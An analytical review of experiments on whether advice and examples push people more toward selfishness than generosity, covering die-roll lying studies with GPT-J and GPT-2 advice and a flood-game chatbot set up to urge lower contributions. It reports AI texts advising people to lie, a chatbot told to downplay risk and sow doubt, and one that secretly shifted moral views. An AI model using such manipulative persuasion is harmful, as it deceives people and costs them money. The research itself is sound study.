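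However, donors' own past gifts affected whether their example was higher or lower than what they had last given. Someone who normally gives about $120 but gave $300 after a good year would receive a lower example in either case, and would probably give less this year whatever the example. Someone who normally gives $120 but managed only $50 last year would receive a higher example and would probably give more anyway. The drops may also be bigger than the rises, because an unusually large gift can be hundreds of dollars above normal, while an unusually small one can't fall below zero. The fairest comparison would be among donors who had given between $75 and $180, since the random choice of amount decided whether their example was higher or lower.

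It is also unclear whether renewing members respond to examples at all. Shang and Croson (2009), in *A Field Experiment in Charitable Contribution*, found that hearing about other people's gifts raised donations. A replication, *The Impact of Social Information on the Voluntary Provision of Public Goods* (2015), found no effect, but most of its donors were renewing members, a group that Shang and Croson had also found unresponsive. But Shang and Croson's popular account, *Social Influences in Giving*, reports that renewing members who heard about a $300 gift gave $26.47 more than the year before, compared with 71 cents more for those who heard no example. Van Teunenbroek, Bekkers and Beersma (2020) note that most studies find that this kind of information increases giving, but a sizable number find no effect or a negative one.

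### Examples set by co-workers

A laboratory experiment offers firmer evidence that bad examples can have more influence than good ones. In *Peer effects and social preferences in voluntary cooperation*, Thöni and Gächter (2015) used a *gift-exchange game*, where one participant, the employer, pays two workers the same wage. Each worker then chooses an effort level from 1 to 20. Every extra unit costs the worker 7 points and earns the employer 18 or 35, depending on the session. A selfish worker therefore picks 1 whatever the wage, but many people respond to a good wage with more effort.

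After choosing, the workers learned that they could revise their choice. In one group, 220 workers first saw what their co-worker had chosen. In the control group, 106 workers could revise without seeing it. Only one worker's revision in each pair could count, so nobody had to guess how their co-worker would revise. Neither worker's effort affected the other's pay.

Workers who saw a co-worker's choice revised their own 33% of the time, compared with 23% in the control group. When the co-worker had chosen less effort, 38 workers lowered theirs some or all of the way to that level and 19 did not change it. When the co-worker had chosen more, 13 raised theirs and 49 did not change it. For every unit of difference, workers cut their effort by 0.38 units after seeing a lower choice and raised it by 0.04 after seeing a higher one, an increase that chance could easily explain. Thöni and Gächter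 tested the gap between these two responses and found it clearly significant.

Confusion about the payoffs, which complicates public goods games, probably does not explain this result. Participants could try out choices on a calculator, and all but 11 of the 489 used it to see what would happen if everyone chose the most profitable option. Workers with more experience of the game also responded much like the rest.

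Ordinary concern for the employer doesn't explain it either. A worker who only wants the employer to do well should work less hard when the co-worker works harder, because the employer is already better off. Thöni and Gächter show that most standard theories of altruism and fairness predict either this response or no response. They think conformity, norms or a wish for esteem are more likely explanations.

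But workers who see a higher choice than their own tend to differ from those who see a lower one. A worker who chose 1 can only see an equal or higher choice, and many who choose 1 may never respond to anyone. A worker who chose 15 cares about the employer, or at least about repaying the wage, and will usually see a lower choice. The analysis adjusts for workers' starting effort, but that does not fully separate the difference between good and bad examples from differences between the people who see them. An experimenter could separate these by taking workers who had all chosen, say, 10 and randomly showing them a co-worker who had chosen 5 or 15.

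Dimant (2019), in *Contagion of pro- and anti-social behavior among peers*, likewise found antisocial behaviour generally more contagious than prosocial behaviour. Feeling close to the other person strengthened the spread of antisocial behaviour more than that of prosocial behaviour. The people most susceptible to antisocial examples were themselves antisocial, which fits poorly with the idea that selfish influence works best on people who usually behave well. However, "antisocial" can mean harming others without any gain to oneself, so antisocial influence is not quite the same as a push toward self-interest.

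Bicchieri, Dimant and colleagues (2022) describe a similar pattern in earlier research. They say that seeing people break norms makes others much less willing to comply, while seeing people follow norms has a weaker positive effect, particularly when compliance is costly. They cite Thöni and Gächter's experiment, so their summary is not fully independent evidence.

### Stories, examples and instructions

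Experimenters can also deliver the push themselves, which makes it more like an instruction. Hillenbrand and Verrina describe a 2014 experiment by Dal Bó and Dal Bó in which the experimenter presented moral arguments for contributing to a public good. Dal Bó and Dal Bó also tried messages explaining that a self-interested player would contribute nothing. These had no effect, but contributions were already so low by then that they could hardly have fallen further.

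| Influence | Choice | Study | Stronger direction | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story | Giving | Hillenbrand and Verrina | Prosocial | Selfish stories were less convincing |
| Example | Giving | Croson and Shang | Selfish, about two to one | Past gifts decided who got which example |
| Example | Cooperating, as effort for an employer | Thöni and Gächter | Selfish, 0.38 against 0.04 | Low-effort workers may be harder to move |
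| Example | Prosocial and antisocial behaviour | Dimant | Antisocial | Antisocial acts may bring no gain |
| Message from the experimenter | Cooperating | Dal Bó and Dal Bó | Unclear | Contributions had little room to fall |

Examples seem to push people toward selfishness more easily than toward generosity, and stories seem to do the opposite, but this pattern rests on very few studies. Only one experiment tested stories in both directions. The type of choice does not explain the difference between examples and stories, because it appears even between the two studies of giving.

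A difference in design probably doesn't fully explain this. In the radio and gift-exchange studies, generous people mostly received the selfish examples and less generous people the prosocial ones, whereas Hillenbrand and Verrina showed both kinds of story to both types of people. Their results by type allow a rough check that counts only the prosocial types who read selfish stories and the selfish types who read prosocial ones. The prosocial stories still had the larger effect, at 1.17 points compared with 0.61 in the laboratory and 0.58 compared with 0.22 online.

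Another possibility is that an example changes what people believe is normal. Someone who learns that a co-worker is doing the minimum learns that other people do that. Hillenbrand and Verrina deliberately removed most of this information from their stories by showing every dictator the same graph of past choices. Also, nobody in the example studies urged participants to do anything, so they had less reason to fear looking easily led. If this explanation is right, an adviser who says "most people would keep the money" may have more success than one who argues that keeping it is fine.

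People may also respond differently to excuses they make themselves than to excuses they hear from someone else. Hillenbrand and Verrina cite a 2011 dictator game by Andreoni and Rao, in which giving rose whenever recipients could send a message and fell when only dictators could. Perhaps writing to the recipient let dictators justify themselves, and people accept their own justifications more readily than a stranger's.

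Some results do not fit the pattern. Hillenbrand and Verrina mention work by Krupka and Weber (2009) in which learning how others had behaved made people more generous, even when few of the others had been generous. In a trust game from 1995, players returned more money after seeing selfish behaviour from earlier rounds. Selfish examples may sometimes remind people of the norm instead of weakening it.

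The largest gap is lying, which none of the experiments in the table measured. Evidence on cheating, a related behaviour, is mixed. Bicchieri and colleagues cite research by Gino and others among the evidence that seeing violations strongly discourages compliance. But Hillenbrand and Verrina cite a 2009 study by Gino and colleagues in which drawing attention to an opportunity to cheat reduced unethical behaviour.

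## Written AI advice to lie or to be honest

Leib and colleagues measured lying for profit, which the experiments on human influence did not. They gave 1,817 people the private die-roll task. Some first read a short text advising them to lie, others read one advising honesty, and a control group read nothing. The texts came from other participants or from GPT-J, a small open-source language model from 2021.

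### How people and GPT-J wrote the advice

Leib and colleagues first had 367 advisers each write a text for a stranger who would later roll a die and earn more for reporting a higher number. Half the advisers could earn £3 if a reader reported the true roll, and the other half if a reader reported a six. They had to write at least 50 words and could not mention their bonus. They also could not use numbers, because a model trained on their texts might then have put random numbers in its own advice.

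The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-J, meaning they trained the existing model further on a small set of examples. They trained one version on the honesty texts and the other on the texts that recommended lying. The two versions produced 302 texts in response to a one-line instruction to write advice for the die-rolling game, and 257 of these were short enough to use.

Human and AI texts then went through the same screening. Two coders, who did not know about the experimental groups, checked whether each text was coherent, gave clear advice and followed the writing rules. They also judged which behaviour it encouraged. A text passed only if the coders agreed. Of the AI texts, 79% passed, compared with 57% of human texts that recommended honesty and 65% of human texts that recommended lying. Leib and colleagues also required a middling score on an automatic grammar check. They then drew 20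 texts at random for each combination of writer (human or AI) and advice (honesty or lying), 80 in all.

This procedure made the AI advice resemble the human advice, because GPT-J had learned from the human texts and the screening removed its worst failures. If the two kinds of advice have the same effect, that is only weak evidence that AI systems in general are as persuasive as people. Nobody rated how convincing the texts were, as raters did for Hillenbrand and Verrina's stories, so the advice to lie may have been more convincing than the advice to be honest.

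### What people reported

Participants rolled a die at home, or used an online one, and typed in the result. Each point they reported was worth £0.50, up to £3 for a six, but only one participant in ten received this money, so each extra point was worth 5p on average. The instructions said that the money came out of the researchers' budget. Before starting, everyone had to show they understood that their pay depended on the number they reported, not the number they rolled.

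One of the nine groups received no advice, and the other eight covered every combination of direction, writer and disclosure. "Disclosed" means participants learned whether an algorithm or another participant had written their text. The rest learned that there was a 50% chance of either. The table shows the average report in each group that read advice. The average without advice was 3.99, and honest reporting would give about 3.5.

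| | Source undisclosed | Source disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| AI advice to lie | 4.60 | 4.62 |
| Human advice to lie | 4.59 | 4.59 |
| AI advice to be honest | 4.01 | 4.07 |
| Human advice to be honest | 3.93 | 3.88 |

When people were not told the source of the advice, AI advice to lie raised the average report by 0.61 points, an increase very unlikely to be due to chance. AI advice to be honest barely changed the average. The share of people reporting a six rose from 20.66% without advice to 32.44% after AI advice to lie, but only to 21.94% after AI advice to be honest. Honest reporting would have produced a share of 16.67%.

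The European's headline *AI found to make people 15% more likely to lie, study warns* misstates the main result. The average reported roll rose 15%, from 3.99 to 4.60. The excess over the average expected from honest reporting more than doubled, from 0.49 to 1.10 points. Neither figure measures how many people lied, because one person can inflate a roll by one point and another by five.

The extra sixes explain only about half of the increase. Among people who reported something other than a six, the average was about 3.5 in the control group and 3.9 after AI advice to lie. If everyone had reported honestly, it would be 3.0. Many people therefore seem to have inflated their rolls without reporting a six. That fits the advice, since about half the AI texts recommended reporting the highest number and most of the others recommended reporting a number higher than the actual roll.

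### Testing the asymmetry

Leib and colleagues compare advice to lie and advice to be honest with no advice and with each other. They do not test whether the effects of the two kinds of advice, each measured against no advice, differ in size.

In their published figures, the selfish effect is 0.61 and the effect of honesty advice is −0.02, which is negative because reports rose very slightly, so the asymmetry is 0.63. With about 200 people in each group, its standard error is roughly 0.27, which gives a 95% range from about 0.1 to 1.15. Equal effects are therefore unlikely, although the asymmetry could be small.

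Neither the writer of the advice nor disclosure made a detectable difference, so all eight groups that read advice can be pooled. The asymmetry is then 0.60, with a standard error of about 0.22. Pooling adds more than a thousand people but reduces the uncertainty only a little, because every group is still compared with the same 213 people in the control group, who account for nearly nine-tenths of the uncertainty that remains.

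The asymmetry looks much less certain given how much each kind of advice could change lying. Honesty advice could lower it by at most 0.49 points, while advice to lie could raise it by up to 2.01 points and achieved about 30% of that. The 95% range for the effect of AI honesty advice runs from a fall of 0.28 points to a rise of 0.31. A fall of 0.28 would have removed more than half of the lying, and the experiment could easily have missed it.

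Pooling all the honesty texts, human and AI, narrows this range only slightly, and they could still have removed up to half of the lying. The best estimate is that they removed about 3% of it, while the advice to lie produced about 30% of the possible increase in lying. The standard error of that 27-point gap is about 26 points, so chance could explain it. Dividing each effect by the size of the change the text asked for gives a similar answer, if honesty texts asked people to report the truth and the others asked them to report a six.

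The raw asymmetry shows how the advice changed the amount the researchers paid out, but it does not establish that people are more receptive to advice to lie. The control group's excess of 0.49 could arise if about a fifth of its members claimed a six whatever they rolled. The true share of liars was probably higher, because many of the lies were smaller, but most of the group may still have been honest. If so, there were more people whom advice to lie could sway than people whom advice to be honest could, as in Bénabou and colleagues' model of a group that mostly behaves well.

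### Why the honesty advice may have failed

All participants, including the control group, already had instructions to report their roll accurately, so honesty advice mostly repeated those instructions. Advice to lie contradicted them and may have reassured some participants that they could ignore them.

The honesty texts also made some poor arguments. At least seven of the 20 AI texts warned about getting caught or losing out, and one claimed that the computer could see everything, which people rolling a die at home had good reason to doubt. Another AI text was garbled and told readers to make sure both dice showed the same number. Two combined a plea for honesty with encouragement to roll high. The human texts had similar problems. One falsely warned that liars would earn nothing, and another told readers to report the truth but added that there was no penalty for lying.

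Lying was easier to argue for in this setting. Twelve of the 20 AI texts that advised it correctly pointed out that nobody would see the roll or find out. These texts had flaws too, and three of them recommended reporting the highest number the reader saw or rolled, which an honest person could do. But the threat of punishment is a weak argument for honesty when punishment is impossible. Appeals to fairness or to the value of accurate research, which some texts made, do not have that weakness. The experiment did not compare these appeals with the threats, so we cannot tell whether honesty advice fails in general or whether much of this particular advice was bad.

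### Norms, excuses and responsibility

After reporting their rolls, participants rated how socially appropriate, how common and how justifiable it was to report a higher number than the one rolled. The table gives average ratings, on a scale from 0 to 100, for participants who did not know who had written their advice.

| Reporting more than you rolled is... | No advice | AI advice to lie | AI advice to be honest |
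|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriate | 24.7 | 33.7 | 21.9 |
| Common | 66.0 | 75.1 | 62.9 |
| Justifiable | 29.4 | 41.4 | 28.7 |

Advice to lie clearly raised all three ratings, and honesty advice had no detectable effect on any of them. Limited room for the ratings to fall is less of a problem here, because opinions of lying could have dropped a long way. Honesty advice lowered the justifiability rating by less than a point, when it could have fallen by 29. On appropriateness, however, each kind of advice moved the rating just over a tenth as far as it could have, so the ratings are also inconclusive.

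The ratings looked similar when participants knew the source of the advice. They rated lying as more justifiable after advice to lie (41.0) than after advice to be honest (28.5). They also rated it as more appropriate (33.9 versus 26.0) and more common (76.0 versus 66.7). Leib and colleagues found no sign that it mattered whether a person or an AI had written the advice.

These results fit the idea that the advice gave people a way to justify lying. They give less support to the idea that people lied because they could blame the adviser. On average, participants held themselves mostly responsible for what they reported. On a scale from 0 (the participant was fully responsible) to 100 (the adviser was fully responsible), the average was 28.3 for AI advice and 27.0 for human advice. Participants who thought lying was more justifiable or more common reported higher numbers, but those who assigned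 more responsibility to the adviser did not.

However, everyone gave these ratings after reporting. Somebody who had just lied might call lying justifiable to feel better about it, so Leib and colleagues don't draw causal conclusions.

The guilt ratings are harder to interpret. On another scale from 0 to 100, average guilt was 8.2 without advice, 11.2 after advice to lie and 4.1 after advice to be honest. If advice to lie had given people a complete excuse, guilt should not have risen, although the rise was of borderline statistical significance. The low guilt after honesty advice is more surprising, because those readers reported nearly the same numbers as the control group. Perhaps slightly more of them told the truth, but too few to affect the average noticeably. Or perhaps reading about honesty made people reluctant to admit guilt.

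### Telling people that an AI wrote the advice

Telling people that an AI had written the advice to lie made no detectable difference to what they reported. The average report was 4.62 when they were told and 4.60 when they were not. The 95% range for the difference runs from −0.25 to 0.29, so telling them may have weakened the advice's effect by as much as 40% or made it considerably stronger.

The experiment was also a mild test of disclosure, because even participants who weren't told the source knew there was an even chance that an algorithm had written their text. It therefore compared certainty about the source with suspicion, not with a false belief that a person had written the advice. People who had assumed their adviser was human might react more strongly to learning the truth.

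Participants who were not told whether an AI or a person had written the advice could not tell from the text. They could win £1 by guessing the source, and 401 out of 803 were right, almost exactly half. They guessed "AI" about 57% of the time for both AI and human texts. Because the texts were so similar, telling participants the source changed only what they knew about the writer.

People seem to value AI advice less when they know it comes from an AI. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, participants who had seen the quality of GPT-4's advice preferred it in 47% of ethical dilemmas when they knew its source, and in 53.7% when they did not. But these are stated preferences, whereas Leib and colleagues measured what people did when following the advice earned them money. Someone who says they prefer a human adviser may still use an AI's advice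 as permission to report a six they didn't roll.

The source may matter more when the advice is about helping others. According to *Chatbot or Humanaut?* (2024), players gave or cooperated more after human advice than after AI advice in a dictator game, a public goods game and a stag hunt. In a stag hunt, two players do best if both cooperate, but a lone cooperator does badly. The players also preferred human advice and were more willing to pay for it.

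That result doesn't isolate the effect of the label, though, because the advice also differed. In *Chatbot or Humanaut?*, Babin and Chauhan (2026) found that the human texts were more specific and focused more on norms, while the AI texts guided readers through the reasoning and discussed risk and strategy. A text that presents a moral choice as a strategic problem might produce less generosity whether it is attributed to a human or an AI. Leib and colleagues mostly avoided this difference by training GPT-J on human texts.

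### When the adviser shares the gain

Advisers with a fixed £3 target might write differently from advisers who profit from every extra point. Leib and colleagues therefore recruited another 207 advisers, who earned the same amount as the reader. If the reader reported a four, the adviser and the reader each received £2. These advisers could recommend whatever they liked, and the researchers again trained GPT-J on their texts.

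After screening, 16 of the 20 human texts and 11 of the 20 AI texts recommended lying. Another 793 participants each read one of the texts before reporting a roll. When the source was undisclosed, the average report was 4.57 after human advice and 4.26 after AI advice. When it was disclosed, the averages were 4.47 after human advice and 4.56 after AI advice. All four were above the control group's 3.99, although chance could explain the difference between 3.99 and 4.26.

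This is closer to advice from a business that earns more when its customers cheat. Most of these advisers promoted lying without being told to. Although nearly half the AI texts recommended honesty, the mixture still raised reports on average. The averages combine both kinds of text, so they don't show the effect of the texts recommending honesty.

### The earlier experiment with GPT-2

*The corruptive force of AI-generated advice* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier, similar experiment with 1,572 participants, which used texts from GPT-2, an even older model. Participants played a version of the die roll in pairs. The first player rolled and reported a number, and the second saw that report before rolling and reporting. The pair earned money only if the reports matched, and higher matches paid more, from $0.50 each for two ones to $3 each for two sixes. Only the first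 player received advice.

First players reported an average of 4.22 without advice, 4.99 after AI advice to lie and 4.22 after AI advice to be honest. These figures come from the groups that did not know for certain where the advice came from. Again, disclosing the source made no detectable difference.

Honesty advice had more room to lower reports in this experiment, since the control group was already 0.72 points above honest reporting, but it had no measurable effect. Advice to lie raised reports by 0.77 points, which was 43% of the room it had to raise them. If the participants were spread evenly over the nine groups, the 0.77-point difference between the two effects has a standard error of about 0.28, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. As a share of the available room, the difference is 43 percentage points with a standard error of about 26, which is suggestive but does not rule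 out equal effects.

Lying was not purely selfish in this game. A first player who claimed a six gave the partner a more valuable number to match, so lying could feel like teamwork. Following the honesty advice then meant giving up both players' chance of a large payment. The pattern was much the same in a later version with a single player, so loyalty to a partner is unlikely to be the whole explanation. But the same team ran both experiments in much the same way, so they are not fully independent evidence.

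### Repeating the test with newer models

GPT-2 and GPT-J are far weaker than the models behind today's chatbots. Participants also read one fixed text of at most 100 words and could not ask questions or raise objections. A current model could answer doubts and tailor its argument to the person, whether it argued for lying or for honesty. Since some of the old honesty texts were so poor, better writing might strengthen honesty advice more than advice to lie, but it might also give people more convincing excuses for lying.

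No published experiment appears to have settled this by repeating the die-roll test with new participants and a current model. Deer, Krishna and Zhang (2025), in *Replication Report*, reanalysed the original data from the GPT-J experiment and confirmed the size and statistical significance of its main results, which also held up under other reasonable methods of analysis. The reanalysis makes a calculation error unlikely, but it does not test whether other people would respond the same way or whether better honesty advice would work.

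Other recent studies address different questions. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, participants write instructions for a human or machine agent that reports die rolls on their behalf, so the person influences the machine. GPT-4 wrote both selfish and prosocial advice for *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), but the main outcome is how severely others punish the people who received the advice.

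Some evidence suggests that newer chatbots can make people's moral judgements stricter as well as more lenient. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 participants discussed moral scenarios with a chatbot that was secretly trying to change their judgements. Their judgements moved in whichever direction it argued, and the shifts were larger two weeks later. But participants in that study didn't have to give up any money to follow the stricter standard, whereas an honest report in the die-roll task could cost up to £2.50.

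## A chatbot that urges players to give more or less to a group

Møller and colleagues gave people a chatbot they could argue with, whereas the die-roll participants had only a fixed text. In their experiment, 1,283 participants played 307 games in which a small group had to collect enough tokens to prevent a fictional flood. In some games a chatbot urged every player to give more, and in others it urged every player to give less. The experiment also had a control group.

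This is the most direct test so far of whether an AI moves people further towards self-interest than towards cooperation. The chatbot that urged people to give less had the larger and longer-lasting effect. But it also asked for bigger changes, and groups' contributions had more room to fall than to rise.

### How the flood game works

In each of five rounds, every player receives 10 tokens and decides how many to give to the group. The target is six tokens per player, or 30 for a group of five. If the group reaches it, everyone keeps the tokens they did not give. If the group falls short, there is an 80% chance that a flood wipes out everyone's earnings for that round. Each token kept is worth five cents, so a player can earn up to 50 cents a round on top of a $3 fee. Players learn the group's total after each round, but not who gave what.

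Whether giving is in a player's own interest depends on how much the others give. Suppose the other four players give a total of 24 tokens. If the fifth gives six, the group reaches its target of 30 and the fifth keeps four tokens for certain. If the fifth gives nothing, they have a 20% chance of keeping ten tokens, which is worth two on average. So even a selfish player should give six. But if the other four have already given 30, or so little that the group can't reach 30, the fifth player does best by giving nothing.

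A group can therefore settle into one of two patterns, with everyone giving six tokens or everyone giving nothing. In either case, no player gains by being the only one to change their contribution. Each player keeps four tokens a round if everyone gives six, but an average of two if everyone gives nothing.

### One round with a chatbot

Players in the control condition had 30 seconds to choose a contribution, and that choice was final. In the other five conditions, players entered a provisional pledge, received some kind of push, and then confirmed or changed the pledge. Everyone in a group was in the same condition.

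One condition used a fixed message recommending high contributions, reworded each round. The other four used a chatbot that was either cooperative or selfish and either personalised or not. In these four, a player pledged a contribution, such as seven tokens, and then exchanged text messages with the chatbot for at least 30 seconds. The chatbot had access to the pledge, the player's earlier contributions and their previous conversations. After the exchange, the player made a final choice and learned whether the group had reached its target.

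For personalisation, Møller and colleagues used a nine-question test of social value orientation that players took before the game. They classified a player as cooperative, individualistic or competitive if at least six answers fitted that type. Nobody qualified as competitive, and some players fitted no type.

The personalised cooperative chatbot appealed to duty with cooperative players and was meant to make them feel slightly guilty about letting the group down. With individualistic players, it presented contributions as insurance against losing everything. The personalised selfish chatbot told cooperative players that others were taking advantage of them, and told individualistic players that every token they gave was money lost.

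The insurance argument makes it harder to draw conclusions about altruism, because the chatbot told individualistic players that giving more would protect their own money. If they gave more as a result, they may only have become more careful about their earnings.

### The effects on giving and earnings

The table shows the results across all five rounds.

| Condition | Players | Games | Average contribution | Targets met, out of 5 | Average bonus |
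|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 241 | 52 | 6.30 | 3.75 | $0.68 |
| Fixed message | 207 | 51 | 6.35 | 3.76 | $0.70 |
| Cooperative AI, not personalised | 217 | 50 | 6.62 | 4.29 | $0.72 |
| Cooperative AI, personalised | 199 | 52 | 6.57 | 4.20 | $0.71 |
| Selfish AI, not personalised | 206 | 50 | 5.62 | 2.54 | $0.54 |
| Selfish AI, personalised | 213 | 52 | 5.41 | 2.04 | $0.49 |

The cooperative chatbots raised the average contribution by about 0.3 tokens, while the selfish ones lowered it by 0.68 and 0.89. These changes affected group success more than one might expect from their size. Control groups reached the target in 75% of rounds, compared with about 85% for groups with a cooperative chatbot and 51% or 41% for groups with a selfish one. The fixed message made almost no difference over the whole game.

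The selfish chatbot had a larger effect when it was personalised, but the cooperative one did not. In the first round, however, the personalised cooperative chatbot raised contributions more than the non-personalised version.

The selfish chatbots also made players poorer. Average bonuses were 21% lower than in the control group when the chatbot's advice was not personalised and 28% lower when it was. Players kept more tokens each round but lost them more often. A player who followed the advice might have earned more if everyone else had ignored it, but the chatbot gave every member of the group the same kind of advice. Many players may therefore have misjudged their own interests rather than become more willing to profit at other people's expense.

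The chatbot's instructions encouraged that mistake by telling it to play down the risk of a flood. For individualistic players, they suggested the line "80% is just a probability, maximize expected value". But if a player's six tokens would bring the group to its target, giving them has the higher expected value, at four tokens compared with two for giving nothing.

Among cooperative players, only the selfish chatbots detectably changed contributions relative to the control group. Individualistic players showed the reverse pattern, and the personalised cooperative chatbot significantly raised their contributions. These results fit Bénabou and colleagues' theory of excuses and responsibility stories.

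It also means that the overall asymmetry may depend on who is playing. A group with more individualistic players might show a smaller asymmetry, or none. But in Møller and colleagues' regressions, a player's type had only a marginal and very uncertain relationship with contributions. The experiment also had relatively few individualistic players, so it could easily have missed an effect of the selfish chatbots on them.

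### Were the two pushes comparable?

Møller and colleagues conclude that selfish persuasion had the larger effect, which is true of the raw figures. But they do not adjust for differences in what the chatbot requested (giving two or three tokens fewer, versus one more) or in how far players could lower or raise their contributions. The adjusted figures below are not in their paper, but come from dividing its published averages.

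| | Cooperative AI, not personalised | Cooperative AI, personalised | Selfish AI, not personalised | Selfish AI, personalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in contribution | +0.32 | +0.27 | −0.68 | −0.89 |
| Size of change per token requested | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.23 to 0.34 | 0.30 to 0.45 |
| Share of room to move, contributions | 9% | 7% | 11% | 14% |
| Change in targets met | +0.54 | +0.45 | −1.21 | −1.71 |
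| Share of room to move, targets met | 43% | 36% | 32% | 46% |

For each token requested, the selfish chatbots moved players by 0.23 to 0.45 tokens and the cooperative ones by 0.27 to 0.32. These ranges overlap, so the larger request could explain the whole difference. It might also explain little of it, if people respond less than proportionally to large requests.

The larger request may itself have arisen because players had more room to lower their pledges than to raise them. Nobody told either chatbot how many tokens to ask for. A player who has pledged seven can give at most three more but could give seven fewer, so a chatbot arguing for less can ask for a bigger change. The same would be true outside the laboratory wherever people already behave fairly well.

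The asymmetry in targets met almost disappears when each effect is divided by the largest change possible in its direction. Control groups missed 1.25 targets per game on average. The cooperative chatbots prevented about 40% of those failures, and the selfish chatbots turned about 39% of the control groups' successes into failures.

An invented example shows why the raw numbers look so unequal. Eight groups of five players give totals of 27, 29, 30, 31, 31, 32, 34 and 38 tokens. As in the control group, players give an average of 6.3 tokens each, and three-quarters of the groups reach the target. If a chatbot adds two tokens to every total, one more group succeeds. If it removes two, three more groups fail. The size of the change is the same in both cases, but removing tokens affects more outcomes because more groups start just above the target than just below it.

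This explains the difference in targets better than the difference in contributions. The selfish chatbots changed contributions somewhat more, even as a share of how far contributions could move in each direction. But that comparison assumes the cooperative chatbots' target was for everyone to give all ten tokens, which would leave players with no earnings. If the target was seven or eight, the cooperative chatbots achieved a much larger share of the possible change.

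Møller and colleagues test each chatbot against the control group, but not whether the selfish and cooperative effects differ in size. With the two versions of each chatbot combined, the raw difference in size is about one target per game. Its uncertainty depends on how much games varied, which can't be determined from the published averages. If the number of targets met had a standard deviation of 1.3, which is only a guess, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.4. The difference would then be unlikely to be due to chance, but could be anywhere from 0.2 to 1.8 targets.

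### Problems with the control group

Unlike the chatbot groups, the control group had no conversation and no chance to revise a pledge. Revising probably made little difference by itself, because players who saw the fixed message could also revise, and they gave almost exactly as much as the control group. But no group talked to a neutral chatbot, so comparisons with the control group can't separate the effect of the advice from the effect of having a conversation.

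Such a chatbot might have lowered contributions whatever it argued for, because players in the flood game may have suspected that the others had chatbots too. In *Cooperation and Coordination When Others May Use AI*, Atella-Suri and Kube found that people contributed less to a public good when they knew that other group members might consult an AI, even though they could not use one themselves.

Even a small effect of this kind could account for the asymmetry in contributions. If having a chatbot lowered contributions by a quarter of a token regardless of its advice, the selfish and cooperative arguments would each have moved players by about 0.54 tokens.

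The chatbot groups also lost more players. Each game was meant to have five, but the final data include an average of 4.6 in the control group, 4.1 with the selfish chatbots and 3.8 with the personalised cooperative one. Some people dropped out, and Møller and colleagues excluded others for inactivity or low-quality responses. If cooperative people were more likely to leave when they had to chat, both kinds of chatbot would look worse for cooperation than they were. If uncooperative people were more likely to leave, both would look better than they were, and the true asymmetry would be larger than measured.

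### How long the effects lasted

The selfish chatbots' effects remained statistically significant in every round, while the cooperative chatbots' effects faded. When describing the results, Møller and colleagues write that the cooperative effects faded after the first round, but their abstract refers to the first few rounds.

The averages suggest that the cooperative effect lasted beyond the first round, unless the groups already differed by chance. If every player had given the one extra token that the chatbot typically requested in the first round, and nothing extra later, the five-round average would have risen by 0.2 tokens, but it rose by about 0.3.

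A larger effect also stays significant for longer, even if it fades at the same rate. Suppose an experiment can detect effects of at least 0.5 tokens, and two pushes start with effects of 0.55 and 1.1. If both lose a tenth of their strength each round, the smaller effect drops below 0.5 in the second round, while the larger one is still 0.72 in the fifth. Testing each effect separately would suggest that only the smaller push had stopped working. To compare how long the effects last, Møller and colleagues would have to estimate how quickly each one shrank and test the difference.

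If the selfish effect did fade more slowly, the difference in the size of the chatbots' requests is a poor explanation. Both chatbots repeated their requests every round, so a bigger request should have a bigger effect in each round but wouldn't necessarily make the effect fade more slowly.

The target better explains why the cooperative effect faded. Once a group has collected 30 tokens, further contributions achieve nothing, and players could see when they had gone over. One player told the chatbot that the group had collected 31 tokens last time, when the player gave eight, so seven might still be enough. The group would still have reached the target if nobody else had given less. If all five players had cut their contributions by one token, the total would have fallen to 26.

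But the target cannot explain why the selfish chatbot's effect lasted. A group that has just missed the target has a good reason to give more next time, which should have weakened the chatbot's influence.

Playing down the risk of a flood doesn't explain it well either. That tactic probably helped at the beginning, when players had no experience of the game. But groups with selfish chatbots missed between two and three targets per game, so they would have had about two floods on average, and by the later rounds many players had seen that the danger was real.

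Another part of the selfish chatbot's instructions may better explain the lasting effect. The personalised version was instructed to make cooperative players doubt how much others would give. If the group then missed its target, those doubts would seem justified, even though the chatbots had helped cause the failure.

Players could also have become discouraged without any such warning. *Normative Equivalence in human–AI Cooperation* (Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut, 2026) describes the usual pattern in repeated public goods games, where people stop cooperating when others do not contribute. After one disappointing round, a player in Møller and colleagues' experiment told the chatbot, "I'll stick with 5 and hope the others do what they should." The group needed six tokens per player. If several players react this way, one failure makes the next more likely, and the selfish effect can sustain itself.

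Success can also sustain itself, but a group that reaches its target has no reason to keep increasing its contributions, while a group that loses confidence can stop contributing entirely. Discouragement after failed rounds is therefore the most plausible explanation for a longer-lasting selfish effect. If so, the lasting effect came largely from the group's history rather than from a lasting change in how selfish its members were.

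The evidence for group discouragement is indirect. In Møller and colleagues' regressions, earlier contributions and results generally predict later contributions, but a group of stingy players would fail in one round and give little in the next even if failure discouraged nobody. A clearer test would put players into new groups after each round. If the selfish effect persisted among people who had not failed together, group discouragement could not be the main cause.

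Boredom with the chatbot seems less likely to explain the fading. The share of players who replied to it did not fall significantly over the game, and the number of messages stayed fairly stable. Players did object more when the chatbot suggested giving more, whereas they tended to discuss strategy when it suggested giving less. But the cooperative chatbots still raised pledges within later rounds. Perhaps players began those rounds with lower pledges, and the chatbots only persuaded them to return to what they would otherwise have given.

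Longer conversations were associated with larger effects, particularly in the first round. Players chose how much to write, so this does not show that longer conversations are more persuasive. Players who were already unsure about their pledge may have written more and been more willing to change it.

### Another test in both directions

In *AI Advice and Cooperation*, Aharon, Ploner and Soraperra (2024) had pairs of people play a *prisoner's dilemma* once, to avoid the complications of repeated rounds. Each player chose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. If both cooperated, they earned 5 points each, and if both defected, they earned 2 each. If only one defected, the defector earned 7 and the cooperator 1. Each point was worth 10p.

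Of the 500 participants, 400 could first spend four minutes with a version of ChatGPT that promoted either cooperation or defection. All 400 knew that the other player could use the same chatbot, and half also knew which choice it would promote to both players. The other 100 played without a chatbot.

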